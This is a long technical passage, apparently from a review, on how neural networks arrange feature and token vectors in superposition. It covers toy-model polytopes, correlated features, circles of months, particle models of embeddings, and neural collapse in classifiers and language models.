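and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |Wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (Wᵢ · FWᵢ)(Wᵢ · F⁻¹Wᵢ). It follows that Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ, so the dimensionalities add up to at most m. They reach m only if F stretches or shrinks each feature direction without turning it. Unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, for example, do not meet this condition. Their dimensionalities are 2/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to 1.83 rather than 2.

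To test how close trained models come to the limit, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each, using 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The total dimensionality was close to m in all of them, though it fell slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several eigenspaces. The theorem described above implies that models that reach the limit exactly must divide their features into tight frames in perpendicular subspaces.

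For the narrow models, this result is weaker evidence of structure than it seems, because random directions come almost as close. In 16 dimensions, 1,024 random unit vectors have a total dimensionality of about 15.8. In 512 dimensions, their total is only about 342, so the features of a wide model that reaches 512 are not arranged at random.

### Small shapes in a large space

The models have 30 dimensions, yet all the shapes in the table fit into three or fewer. Elhage and colleagues explain this with the tegum product, which combines two shapes by placing them in perpendicular subspaces with a common centre. A triangle and an opposite pair combine into a triangular bipyramid, three pairs into an octahedron, and a pentagon and a pair into a pentagonal bipyramid. These are Thomson's solutions for five, six and seven charges, respectively.

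Features in different factors of a tegum product do not interfere, so each feature has the dimensionality of its own factor. A triangular bipyramid is the tegum product of a triangle and a pair. Its three triangle features therefore have 2/3 of a dimension each and its two pair features have 1/2 each, for a total of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found features at both values in the same models. They found no line at 3/5, the value each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally.

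A 30-dimensional model can combine many small shapes in this way. For example, ten triangles and ten pairs fit 50 features into 30 dimensions. Each feature interferes with only a few others, which may be why such arrangements appear in the toy model. Elhage and colleagues suggest, but do not show, that solutions of the Thomson problem in higher dimensions may often be products of one-, two- and three-dimensional shapes too.

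Tegum products also weaken the comparison with Thomson's charges. In a model with ten triangles and ten pairs, every pair is at right angles to every triangle, so no pair belongs with a particular triangle, and calling a triangle and a pair a bipyramid adds nothing to the description. The same applies to the octahedron and the pentagonal bipyramid. Among Thomson's solutions for two to eight charges, only the pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and the antiprism remain as separate shapes. The first three are simplices, which minimise a very wide range of energies. The antiprism is the most distinctive match, and Elhage and colleagues single it out because it is much less familiar than the cube and known mainly as a solution of the Thomson problem. However, it also has a lower ReLU energy than the cube, so it is not evidence for Coulomb's law in particular.

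Elhage and colleagues wrote that this geometric structure seems "too elegant to be true" in some ways and that there is a good chance it is "at least partly idiosyncratic to the toy model". They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but considered the geometry "much more uncertain".

Several outside researchers repeated the experiments from a draft of the paper before it was published. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the plot with the plateaus, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the clusters of feature dimensionality. These replications make it unlikely that a programming error produced the results, but they used the same kind of model and data. In a later comment, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original team, reported that the shapes were often cleaner when more features had to share the space and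 when training lasted longer. Clean polytopes therefore seem to require favourable conditions even in toy models.

### Changing the frequency of one feature

Features in real text differ greatly in frequency. To study a simple case of unequal frequencies, Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features in two dimensions. When each feature was present 5% of the time, the features formed a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed the frequency of one feature and kept the other four at 5%.

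The other four features moved away from that feature when it became more frequent and towards it when it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon disappeared: the rare feature's vector shrank to zero, and the other four formed two opposite pairs at right angles to each other.

The pentagon disappears suddenly because, once the fifth feature is rare enough, leaving it out gives a lower total error than keeping it. The error from leaving it out shrinks as the feature becomes rarer. Keeping it imposes a bias on the other four features and distorts their readings, and most of the resulting error remains however rare the fifth feature becomes. For inputs with one active feature, we can estimate where the two errors are equal by assuming a regular pentagon with a bias just large enough to cancel all interference. Omitting the fifth feature is then better once its frequency falls below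 about a third of the others'. With unit vectors and zero biases, a drop of about 6% would be enough. A trained model can also adjust its angles, lengths and biases, so its threshold will differ from both estimates. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the errors of the two arrangements cross in their models. This makes the change a first-order phase change, in which the best arrangement switches from one shape to another without passing through the shapes in between.

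Training did not reliably produce these shapes. Elhage and colleagues had to train each two-dimensional model several times and keep the one with the lowest error, so the clean pentagons are the best of several runs rather than typical results. They report that even three-dimensional models were much easier to train.

### Jumps during training

Shapes can also change abruptly during training. Elhage and colleagues followed one of their large uniform models in which every feature ended up in an opposite pair. The dimensionality of some features jumped between different values instead of approaching 1/2 gradually, and features sometimes swapped places. The training error fell suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Wu and Mossing reproduced the jumps. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth error curves of larger models also consist of many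 small jumps, but they did not test this in a larger model.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind proposed an explanation in another comment on their work. He calculated the exact error of a model with two features, one dimension and no biases. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the error has two separate minima, and training can lead to the better one from far fewer starting points than to the worse one. A model could settle near the worse minimum and later move to the better one. He also found that when both features are frequent and important, there is a solution in which they point in the same direction, with weights of about 1/√2.

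Regular polygons can also slow training for another reason. Chen and colleagues (2023) identified them as critical points of toy models with two dimensions, which means that no small change in the model reduces the error in proportion to the size of the change. This follows from symmetry. If n equal features lie at the corners of a regular polygon, reflecting the plane across the line through one of them swaps other features with one another, and the error stays the same because all features are interchangeable. Moving that feature's vector slightly to the left therefore has the same effect on the error as moving it slightly to the right, so neither movement can reduce the error to first order. Only changes to the vectors' common length or common bias could do so, and when these two numbers are at their best values, changing them gives no first-order improvement either.

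The argument applies to every regular polygon, even those far from the best arrangement. Gradient descent follows the slope of the error, so it slows down near critical points, where the slope is close to zero. A polygon that appears partway through training may therefore be temporary, and its presence does not show that it minimises any energy.

### A different output function

The ReLU strongly favours negative interference in the toy model, so a model with another output function may produce other shapes. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) examined a model with a quadratic objective, and Shi and colleagues summarise their results. The features in this model are independent, with zero mean and equal variance. Scherlis and colleagues measured the capacity of each feature, which is the same quantity as feature dimensionality.

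Whether features share dimensions in the quadratic model depends on their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average second power. Sharing can be optimal only when the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Sparse features often meet this condition. For example, a feature that is nonzero with probability p, and is then either +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which is above 3 when p is below 1/3. The model then represents each of the most important features in its own dimension, omits the least important ones and represents those in between in shared dimensions.

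With a quadratic function in place of the ReLU, the features that share dimensions can form a single large block where the ReLU model would form many small polytopes. This is probably because the quadratic function doesn't remove negative values as the ReLU does, so opposite pairs and triangles lose their advantage. The block's vectors still form a tight frame when the model uses its full capacity, but a tight frame of many vectors may not have a familiar shape. Sachan also reported that the boundaries between storing, sharing and omitting a feature changed considerably with the choice of output function. Features therefore share dimensions in more than one kind of model, but the small polytopes depend on the ReLU or a similar function.

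### Training on a limited number of examples

In the experiments described above, the models received new random inputs throughout training. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of model on fixed sets of examples. Their main experiments used 10,000 features in two dimensions. Each feature had a 0.1% chance of being present in an example, so an average example contained about ten features. The researchers rescaled every example to length 1.

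Models trained on few examples memorised the examples rather than learning the features. A model trained on T examples placed their activations at the corners of a regular polygon with T corners, while the feature directions formed no recognisable shape. Each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, calculated with the same formula as for features.

With many training examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the model barely represented the rest. Each of the five had a dimensionality somewhat below 2/5, probably because the other 9,995 directions were short but not zero and together added noticeably to the denominator. With an intermediate number of examples, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape, and the error on new inputs was higher than with fewer or more examples.

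The same architecture can arrange features in a pentagon and memorised examples in a polygon with any number of corners, because the two have different statistics. Features vary in strength and can occur together, whereas a memorised example always has the same strength and never occurs in the same input as another. For memorised examples, a suitable negative bias therefore removes all interference between any number of distinct directions, as shown above for features that are either 0 or 1. Henighan and colleagues confirm that the model can memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length in this way, given enough numerical precision.

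Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, although his models needed about 20,000 examples to learn features, compared with 5,000 in the original. He found that the change comes when each feature has appeared roughly ten times in the training set. He then repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and the model stored that example alongside four features, in place of the pentagon's fifth corner. When he repeated more than five examples, the model stored five of them and no features.

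Jermyn's result means that the geometry of a regular shape in a trained network is not enough to determine what its corners represent. The corners of a pentagon, for example, can represent general properties, individual memorised examples or a mixture of both.

### From a few vectors to thousands

Language models have thousands of dimensions, and many features are probably active at once. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) examined the toy model under conditions closer to these. The main experiment used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input, and varied the number of dimensions.

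Narrow models split the features into two groups, although all the features had the same statistics. The directions in one group had similar, substantial lengths, while those in the other had lengths near zero. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the number of dimensions increased, the first group grew until it contained every feature, which they call full representation. In both cases, the models stored more features than they had dimensions.

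The change comes from a balance between two errors. Leaving out a feature causes an error that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions m. Storing it causes interference, which falls in proportion to 1/m and rises with the number of active features. If an average of E out of n features are active, the two errors become comparable when

m ≈ constant × E log(n/E)

With E = 50 active features out of n = 10,000, E log(n/E) is about 265, and the constant is of order one. Trained models followed this relation when Guo and colleagues varied E.

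Their theory treats the interference in each reading as normally distributed noise and does not use polytopes. The size of the noise depends on the average squared inner product between stored directions. For r features stored in m dimensions, they set this average to (r − m)/(m(r − 1)), the smallest possible value according to frame theory. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 0.0009, so a typical pair of directions is within two degrees of a right angle. Each feature then has about a tenth of a dimension and interferes weakly with thousands of others, unlike a feature in a pentagon, which interferes strongly with four.

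This simplified theory predicts the trained models' error and the number of features they store quite well. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it discards the fine structure of the directions, so its success does not rule out small polytopes in large models. It does suggest that the exact arrangement has little effect on the error when there are many features and dimensions, in which case training would do little to favor an exact shape. Guo and colleagues regard polytopes as typical of models with few active features and few dimensions.

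One result from the pentagon experiment does reappear at this scale. When Guo and colleagues made some features moderately more frequent than others, narrow models stored the frequent features first. Among the stored features, the more frequent ones took up a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference, just as a more frequent feature in the pentagon pushes its neighbours away. The unequal frequencies also lowered the overall error, but the models needed more dimensions before they stored every feature.

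## Experiments with correlated features: when related features attract

The features in the experiments above occurred independently, so every pair was alike. Features of real text are correlated. "December" often appears near "Christmas", while a passage in French is rarely also in German. When features are correlated, the force between two feature directions depends on which features they are, and some pairs attract.

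### Features that always or never occur together

Elhage and colleagues studied this in the toy model by building sets of correlated and anticorrelated features. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether the features are all present or all absent, but their strengths vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is present at a time.

The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension extends to these cases. The table gives the average squared error when each feature is present with probability p. Merged features point in the same direction, each with length 1/√2, so the model estimates each feature's strength as the average of the two.

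| Use of the dimension | Independent features | Always together | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite directions | p²/3 | p/3 | 0 |
| merged | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 | p/3 |
| one feature only, guessing the average of the other | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |

Storing two features in opposite directions causes no error if they never occur together, but it is the worst choice if they always do, because their signals cancel. Merging them into one direction then produces only a quarter as much error.

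Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent two pairs of features in two dimensions. The models placed the two features in each pair in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated, and at right angles when they were correlated. In the correlated case, each feature therefore lay opposite a feature from the other pair.

When there are too few dimensions to put correlated features at right angles, they end up side by side. Three correlated pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon in which partners were neighbours. Six independent features do not form a hexagon, consistent with the earlier calculation that a pentagon with one feature left out has a lower error. Partners can be close because they always occur together, so interference between them distorts their strengths but never creates a false reading of an absent feature.

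The partners merge if the features are frequent. In the three-pair model, no pair merged when each was present in up to about 5% of inputs. One pair merged at frequencies between roughly 5% and 15%, two at 15% to 20%, and all three at 25% to 50%. At higher frequencies, the solution became equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, called principal components. For two correlated features, the largest principal component is their sum, and a model that stores only the sum cannot distinguish them.

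Models with enough dimensions represent correlated features at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a ten-dimensional model on two sets of ten features, with the features in each set correlated with one another. Each set formed a nearly perpendicular basis of the whole space, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. Features that are active together might therefore hardly interfere, even though the model as a whole uses superposition.

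Correlations can also determine which feature sits at which corner without changing the shape. Elhage and colleagues trained a three-dimensional model on two correlated sets of three features. The model first learned a solution like that of a linear model, then usually moved to an octahedron in which every pair of opposite corners held one feature from each set. Six equal charges on a sphere also form an octahedron, but any charge can sit at any corner.

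Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how strongly correlations determine these positions. They trained ten models on each kind of data and checked whether the angle between each pair of classes was similar across models. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation coefficient between models was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. When features only repel each other, their individual positions therefore depend largely on chance.

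### Ten thousand words in the toy model

Synthetic datasets have much simpler correlations than text, so in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model on words. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into lines or paragraphs and combined blocks of 20 consecutive ones into samples. Each sample records which of 10,000 frequent words occur in the block, with a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word absent. The vocabulary leaves out very common words such as prepositions. The training set had 1,621,198 samples, and the validation set had 180,133.

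The samples ignore word order and repetition, so Prieto and colleagues call the method Bag-of-Words Superposition. They use the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, with one column of W per word. The true features are still known, but their correlations and frequencies now come from real text.

### Interference that helps

Suppose two words always occur together, so their features are either both 1 or both 0. A model can store both features in one dimension by giving each the direction +1/√2. Its estimate of the first feature is then ½x₁ + ½x₂, which equals x₁ because x₁ = x₂. The ½x₂ term is interference from the second word, and without it the estimate would be too low. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

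The same can happen with thousands of features. If the samples vary in only m independent directions, WᵀW can be the projection onto those directions, which leaves every sample as it was once the bias has taken care of the averages. The reading of feature i then has two parts:

xᵢ = |Wᵢ|²xᵢ + (1 − |Wᵢ|²)xᵢ

The feature's own direction supplies |Wᵢ|²xᵢ, and interference from the other features supplies exactly the rest of xᵢ, so no ReLU is needed. Real text varies in far more directions, but much of the variation lies in relatively few of them. Interference in a model trained on text is therefore partly useful and partly noise, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of the noise.

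Prieto and colleagues say a feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with another feature's and a linear decoder, one without a ReLU, still recovers it with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a small chosen ε. R² is the share of the feature's variance that the decoder reproduces. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If only a non-linear decoder reaches 1 − ε, the superposition is non-linear, as in the opposite pairs of independent features.

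Weight decay, a common training technique, favours the linear kind. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared weights, which for this model is Σ|Wᵢ|² (ignoring the biases). When a model relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, this sum is roughly the number of stored features, as in the earlier toy models. For a projection onto m dimensions, the sum is exactly m, regardless of how many features it represents.

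A narrow bottleneck, with few dimensions compared with the number of features, has a similar effect. A model with 200 dimensions cannot give 10,000 words well-separated directions, but it can record that a passage is about sport and raise its estimates for many sporting words at once.

### Twelve features in a cycle

Prieto and colleagues first tested these ideas on synthetic data with twelve features, one for each month. Each sample starts from a random point in the year, and months close to that point are likely to be present. With the default settings, the month at that point has a 95% chance of being present, a month three months away has a 12% chance, and the month six months away has a 0.1% chance. Samples contain about 4.3 months on average, so these features are much less sparse than most words.

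The best two-dimensional linear solution for such data is a circle. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. Here it depends only on the number of steps between two months around the year, so we can write it as c(j − k), where c(s) = c(−s). Applying the covariance matrix to a cosine wave with q cycles per year gives the same wave back:

Σₖ c(j − k) cos(2πqk/12) = λ_q cos(2πqj/12), where λ_q = Σₛ c(s) cos(2πqs/12)

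The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are sines and cosines, and λ_q is the variance of the data along each wave of frequency q. When nearby months tend to occur together, the data vary most along the waves with one cycle per year. With the default settings, λ₁ is about 0.90 and the next largest value, λ₂, is 0.16.

A linear model with two dimensions keeps the two components with the most variance, which are the sine and the cosine with one cycle per year. Scaled to unit length, they give month k the direction

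Wₖ = (cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12)) / √6

The twelve directions lie on a circle in calendar order. Each has a squared length of 1/6, so the squared lengths sum to 2, compared with 12 if every feature had unit length. If a sample follows the yearly wave exactly, a month's own direction contributes one sixth of that month's reading and the other eleven contribute the rest.

Prieto and colleagues trained models with and without a ReLU on this data and varied the number of dimensions. Below six dimensions, the ReLU models reproduced the circular structure of the linear models. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged the features in opposite pairs instead. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared.

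The switch near six dimensions makes sense because six opposite pairs need exactly six dimensions. Months half a year apart occur together in only about 0.5% of samples, so they rarely cancel each other. We can calculate the average error per sample for unit vectors in opposite pairs, with zero biases for the paired features and any leftover features replaced by their averages:

| Dimensions | Best linear solution | Opposite pairs |
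|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The two solutions perform similarly at five dimensions, but the pairs perform far better at six. A ReLU model can also improve on the linear solution by setting negative readings to zero, which may be why the circle still appears at five dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues also replaced the cycle with a figure of eight and with a sphere. For the sphere, they used features spread almost evenly over its surface, with neighbours likely to occur together. The ReLU models again had inner products similar to those of the linear models in two and three dimensions, but not in higher dimensions. A model can apparently spread its feature directions over a sphere by copying correlations in the data, without the repulsion that spreads out Thomson's charges.

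### Clusters of words and a circle of months

The models trained on Wikipedia text showed both structures that constructive interference should produce. With 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning formed clusters of, for example, verbs, proper names and sporting terms. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

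These clusters come from plots made with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane, keeping close neighbours together where possible. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but two other methods of the same general type produced similar clusters, so the clusters are less likely to be an artefact of UMAP itself. Clusters also appeared among words that the model reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3. A word can therefore be placed near related words even when the model has stored little about it beyond its topic.

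In the Wikipedia samples, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. The twelve month features of the data form a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two largest principal components, and so do the twelve month directions of a trained model with 1,000 dimensions. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" line up with the months they accompany.

For example, if "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the model's estimate for "Christmas" is about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" add to the estimate, and interference improves the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions almost cancel, so a page that lists the months does not make the model falsely detect "Christmas".

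Words connected with the Beatles depend on context even more. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames have an R² above 0.5 in the validation samples but near zero when each word is presented alone. When a text covers topics related to the band without mentioning it, the negative bias and the ReLU keep the estimate low, so constructive interference and filtering both act on the same word.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a linear decoder on the month features, which reached an R² of 0.98. They conclude that the months are in linear superposition, since none of the month directions were perpendicular to one another. This test is not decisive, because a linear decoder also succeeds when directions are almost perpendicular, and their definition of linear superposition requires only some overlap, however small. The "Christmas" and "Beatles" examples are better evidence that interference helps,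 because they compare the same word with and without the words that usually appear with it.

Non-linear superposition was more common than linear superposition in the Wikipedia models. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 4,073 words in non-linear superposition and 522 in linear superposition, using an R² threshold of 0.5. More than half the vocabulary was in neither group. The 522 words in linear superposition were the most frequent. Some of them may have directions that they barely share with other words, which would also let a linear decoder read them.

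The shapes depend on how many dimensions the model has. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular and stopped forming a ring, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered structure. A ring of months can therefore be a sign that a model is short of dimensions for them.

Prieto and colleagues repeated the main experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with blocks of ten records. They again found clusters and a circle of calendar words, although they describe the circle as months in the text and as days of the week in the figure caption. They also trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103 to predict which words had appeared so far in a passage. The months formed a circle in its output token vectors. This model's architecture is closer to that of a language model, but its task is still to remember a set of words rather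 than to predict the next one.

The circle of months is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. Every word in these models has a single direction, and the activation is a sum of those directions, as the hypothesis requires. The circle appears only when we compare the directions with one another, so finding a circle in a language model is not enough to refute the hypothesis.

### Circles without correlations

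Some networks arrange the vectors for their inputs in circles even when no pair of inputs occurs together more often than any other. A well-known case is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to do this for the numbers 0 to 112. The numbers' token vectors formed circles, even though each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data.

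To explain such cases, they distinguish between two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as "this token is the word cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear function can read from the activation, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network needs both the sine and the cosine of an angle and stores each along its own direction, a plot of the two is a circle, even without superposition.

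A second network learned the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous US cities. Given two cities, it had to choose which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. A linear function fitted to some of the cities' vectors predicted the other cities' coordinates with an average R² of 0.98, so the network had in effect reconstructed the map.

Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the vectors to test whether the networks used these quantities. In each network, the value-coding features occupied less than a tenth of the dimensions.

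| What remained in the vectors | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| only the value-coding features | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| everything except the value-coding features | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks depend heavily on the coordinates and on the sines and cosines. The experiment tests whether the shape matters to the computation, which a plot cannot show. Scaling also affects value-coding and presence-coding features differently. Doubling the strength of "is a month" makes the signal stronger, while doubling a cosine gives a different value, which may not be the cosine of any angle.

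### Number vectors as interacting particles

In modular addition and similar tasks, several researchers have described the token vectors as particles that move under mutual forces during training. Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, call these particles repons and derive the attraction between two of them. Suppose that two inputs should produce the same output and that their vectors are already close. The rest of the network, called the decoder, then acts on both almost like a linear function with some matrix A. If r is half the difference between the two vectors, the part of the error that depends on r is an energy

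U(r) = ½|Ar|²

This is the energy of a spring. The force pulls the vectors together and grows in proportion to their distance, whereas Coulomb's force pushes like charges apart and weakens with distance.

The spring also weakens during training, because the decoder can reduce the error by becoming less sensitive to the difference between the vectors. In one dimension, the two equations of motion imply that A²/(2η_A) − r²/η_x stays constant, where η_A and η_x are the learning rates of the decoder and the vectors. If this quantity is positive, the vectors meet before the spring's force vanishes and the network treats the two inputs alike, whereas if it is negative, they stay apart and the network memorises its training examples. Baek and colleagues varied both learning rates in networks that learned relations among 30 items, such as equality modulo 3. The boundary between generalising and memorising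 followed a constant ratio of the two rates, as the theory predicts.

Mehta, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *Neural Embeddings Evolve as Interacting Particles*, inferred the forces from training. They recorded how the vectors representing numbers moved while a network learned addition, and trained a second network to find an energy function that reproduced the motion. The fitted energy had an attractive part, again quadratic at short range, and a repulsive part resembling the Higgs potential from particle physics, which has a finite peak at zero and is lowest some distance away. A finite peak means that two vectors can occupy the same point, as they can under the ReLU energy but not under Coulomb's law. They describe these results as preliminary, and because the energy function was flexible, others might also fit the observed motion.

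Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, tested the particle description more strictly, using a simulation based on explicit formulas. He studied modular addition in a very small network, where two-dimensional vectors settled into grids and circles. He proposed formulas for two tendencies between pairs of vectors, clustering and alignment, and simulated particles that moved only according to these formulas. The particles formed the same grids and circles, which supports the particle description for this network, though the forces differ from those between equal charges.

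### What the picture of equal charges leaves out

For a linear model, we can write down exactly how correlations change the energy. Let Cᵢⱼ be the covariance of features i and j, and let the bias take care of the averages. The average squared error is then

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ − 2 Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) + Σᵢⱼₖ Cᵢⱼ(Wᵢ · Wₖ)(Wₖ · Wⱼ)

If the features are independent and have equal variance, Cᵢⱼ is zero for every pair of different features, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for linear models. With correlated features, the middle sum lowers the error when positively correlated features point in similar directions and when negatively correlated ones point in opposite directions. The charges must therefore vary from pair to pair, in both sign and size. The last sum involves up to three features at a time, so the error is no longer a sum over pairs, unlike the energy in the Thomson problem.

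The vectors can also change length, whereas Thomson's charges stay on the sphere. Weight decay shrinks every vector, which favours sharing a few directions over keeping many features apart. A ReLU reduces the loss caused by negative interference, and features repel each other again, as in the earlier experiments, when they are sparse and there are enough dimensions. In tasks such as modular addition, the forces depend on which inputs should lead to the same output, so the correlations between inputs are not enough to predict the shape.

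## How evenly language models spread their token vectors

Researchers know a toy model's features in advance, but not a language model's. They can instead measure the angles between the language model's output token vectors, which it stores for each token in its vocabulary. A typical model has 50,000 or more tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and they crowd one another as features do in the toy models.

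### Why next-token training pushes vectors apart

If h is the final activation and wⱼ is the output vector of token j, the softmax function turns the scores wⱼ · h into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(wⱼ · h) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h)

The training error, known as cross-entropy, is −log pᵢ, where i is the token that actually comes next. One step of gradient descent changes each token vector in proportion to

(yⱼ − pⱼ)h

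where yⱼ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. The vector of the correct token moves towards the activation. Every other token vector moves away from it, and the more probability the model gave that token, the larger the movement.

Under strong assumptions, this repulsion also follows from an energy. Suppose that all tokens are equally frequent, that their vectors have length 1, and that the activation before token i has length κ and points exactly along wᵢ. If rᵢⱼ is the squared distance between wᵢ and wⱼ, the error for token i is

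log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−κrᵢⱼ/2))

When the model is nearly always right, the sum inside the logarithm is small, and log(1 + s) is close to s. The total error is then approximately Σ exp(−κrᵢⱼ/2) over all pairs. Under this energy, vectors still repel each other beyond 90 degrees, as charges do, whereas under the ReLU energy the repulsion stops at 90 degrees. The exponential is completely monotonic, so by Cohn and Kumar's theorem, simplices, cross-polytopes and the icosahedron minimise both this energy and Thomson's. When κ is large, the problem approaches the Tammes problem, as it does for steep power laws.

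In real text, a context can have more than one correct continuation. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives the example of "I like", which can continue with "cats" or "dogs". If each follows half the time, training pulls both tokens' vectors towards the same activation until each token has a probability of one half. Training therefore pulls together the vectors of tokens that fit the same contexts, much as it does with correlated features in the toy models.

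The vectors of rare tokens can also end up close together. A rare token is almost never the correct answer, so nearly every training update pushes its vector away from the current activation. If the activations have a direction in common, the vectors of all rare tokens move in the opposite direction.

### Neural collapse in image classifiers

Without shared contexts and rare classes, repulsion can produce an exact shape. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers that continued to train after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They found four regularities, which they named neural collapse:

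- The final activations of all images in a class converge on the average for that class.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart, so they form a simplex.
- The classifier's output vector for each class lines up with the class average.
- The classifier gives the same answer as a rule that picks the nearest class average.

With C classes, the cosine between any two directions in the simplex is −1/(C − 1). For ten classes it is −1/9, an angle of 96.4 degrees. Almost any repulsive force would produce the same simplex.

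A simplex with C corners needs at least C − 1 dimensions. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) asked what replaces it when there are too many classes for a simplex to fit. They fixed the lengths of the activations and class vectors at 1 and divided the scores by a temperature τ, which plays the role of 1/κ above. As τ approaches zero, the error depends only on the class that the network separates worst. The best class vectors then form what Jiang and colleagues call a softmax code, an arrangement that makes the smallest distance between any point and the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them) as large as possible.

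In the plane, a softmax code is a regular polygon. With up to d + 1 classes in d dimensions, it is a simplex. With d + 2 to 2d classes, the largest possible distance is 1, and any set of that many corners of a cross-polytope achieves it. For five classes in three dimensions, both the square pyramid and the triangular bipyramid reach this distance, so maximizing it, like minimizing the ReLU energy, does not single out Thomson's solution.

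The softmax code resembles the solution to the Tammes problem, which uses distances between individual points instead. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two coincide in the plane and for up to d + 1 points in d dimensions, and they conjecture that they always do. They also trained a network with only ten dimensions in its last layer to recognise 100 classes of images. At low temperatures, its class vectors approached the best possible separation.

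With more than d + 1 classes, some pairs of class vectors must be closer than others, so it matters which class goes where. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a network to place four classes in the plane, where the best arrangement is a square. Cats and dogs ended up at neighbouring corners in all five runs. When the researchers fixed them at opposite corners, accuracy on new images was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements. In the toy models with correlated features, repulsion also determined the shape, while the data determined the positions.

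Neural collapse describes what happens on the training data, and its relation to performance on new data is less clear. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which networks with more collapse on the training data did worse on test data.

### Looking for neural collapse in language models

Language models meet none of the usual conditions for neural collapse, as Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse*. The models have far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more frequent than others, the same context can be followed by different tokens, and training usually ends after at most a few passes through the data. Wu and Papyan therefore looked for partial collapse. They trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, 64 to 1,024 dimensions and one to twelve layers on TinyStories,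 a collection of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 distinct tokens.

For each token, Wu and Papyan averaged the final activations that came just before it, then subtracted the overall average. These averages interfered less with each other in larger models, until the cosine between them levelled off at about 0.001. However, the standard deviation of the cosines, divided by their average, increased with model size. Wu and Papyan suggest that interference becomes concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. But the ratio can also increase because the average cosine is very small, so it is not enough to determine how evenly the vectors are spread.

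Wu and Papyan found a clearer trend with a second measure. They rescaled the averages to unit length and calculated log(1/distance) for every pair, and the values became more uniform as the models grew. This measure is the limiting case of the 1/distanceˢ energies as s approaches zero. However, random directions show the same trend, because almost all distances between them are close to √2 in a wider space. For random unit vectors in d dimensions, the standard deviation of log(1/distance) is roughly 1/(2√d), which falls from 0.063 in 64 dimensions to 0.016 in 1,024.

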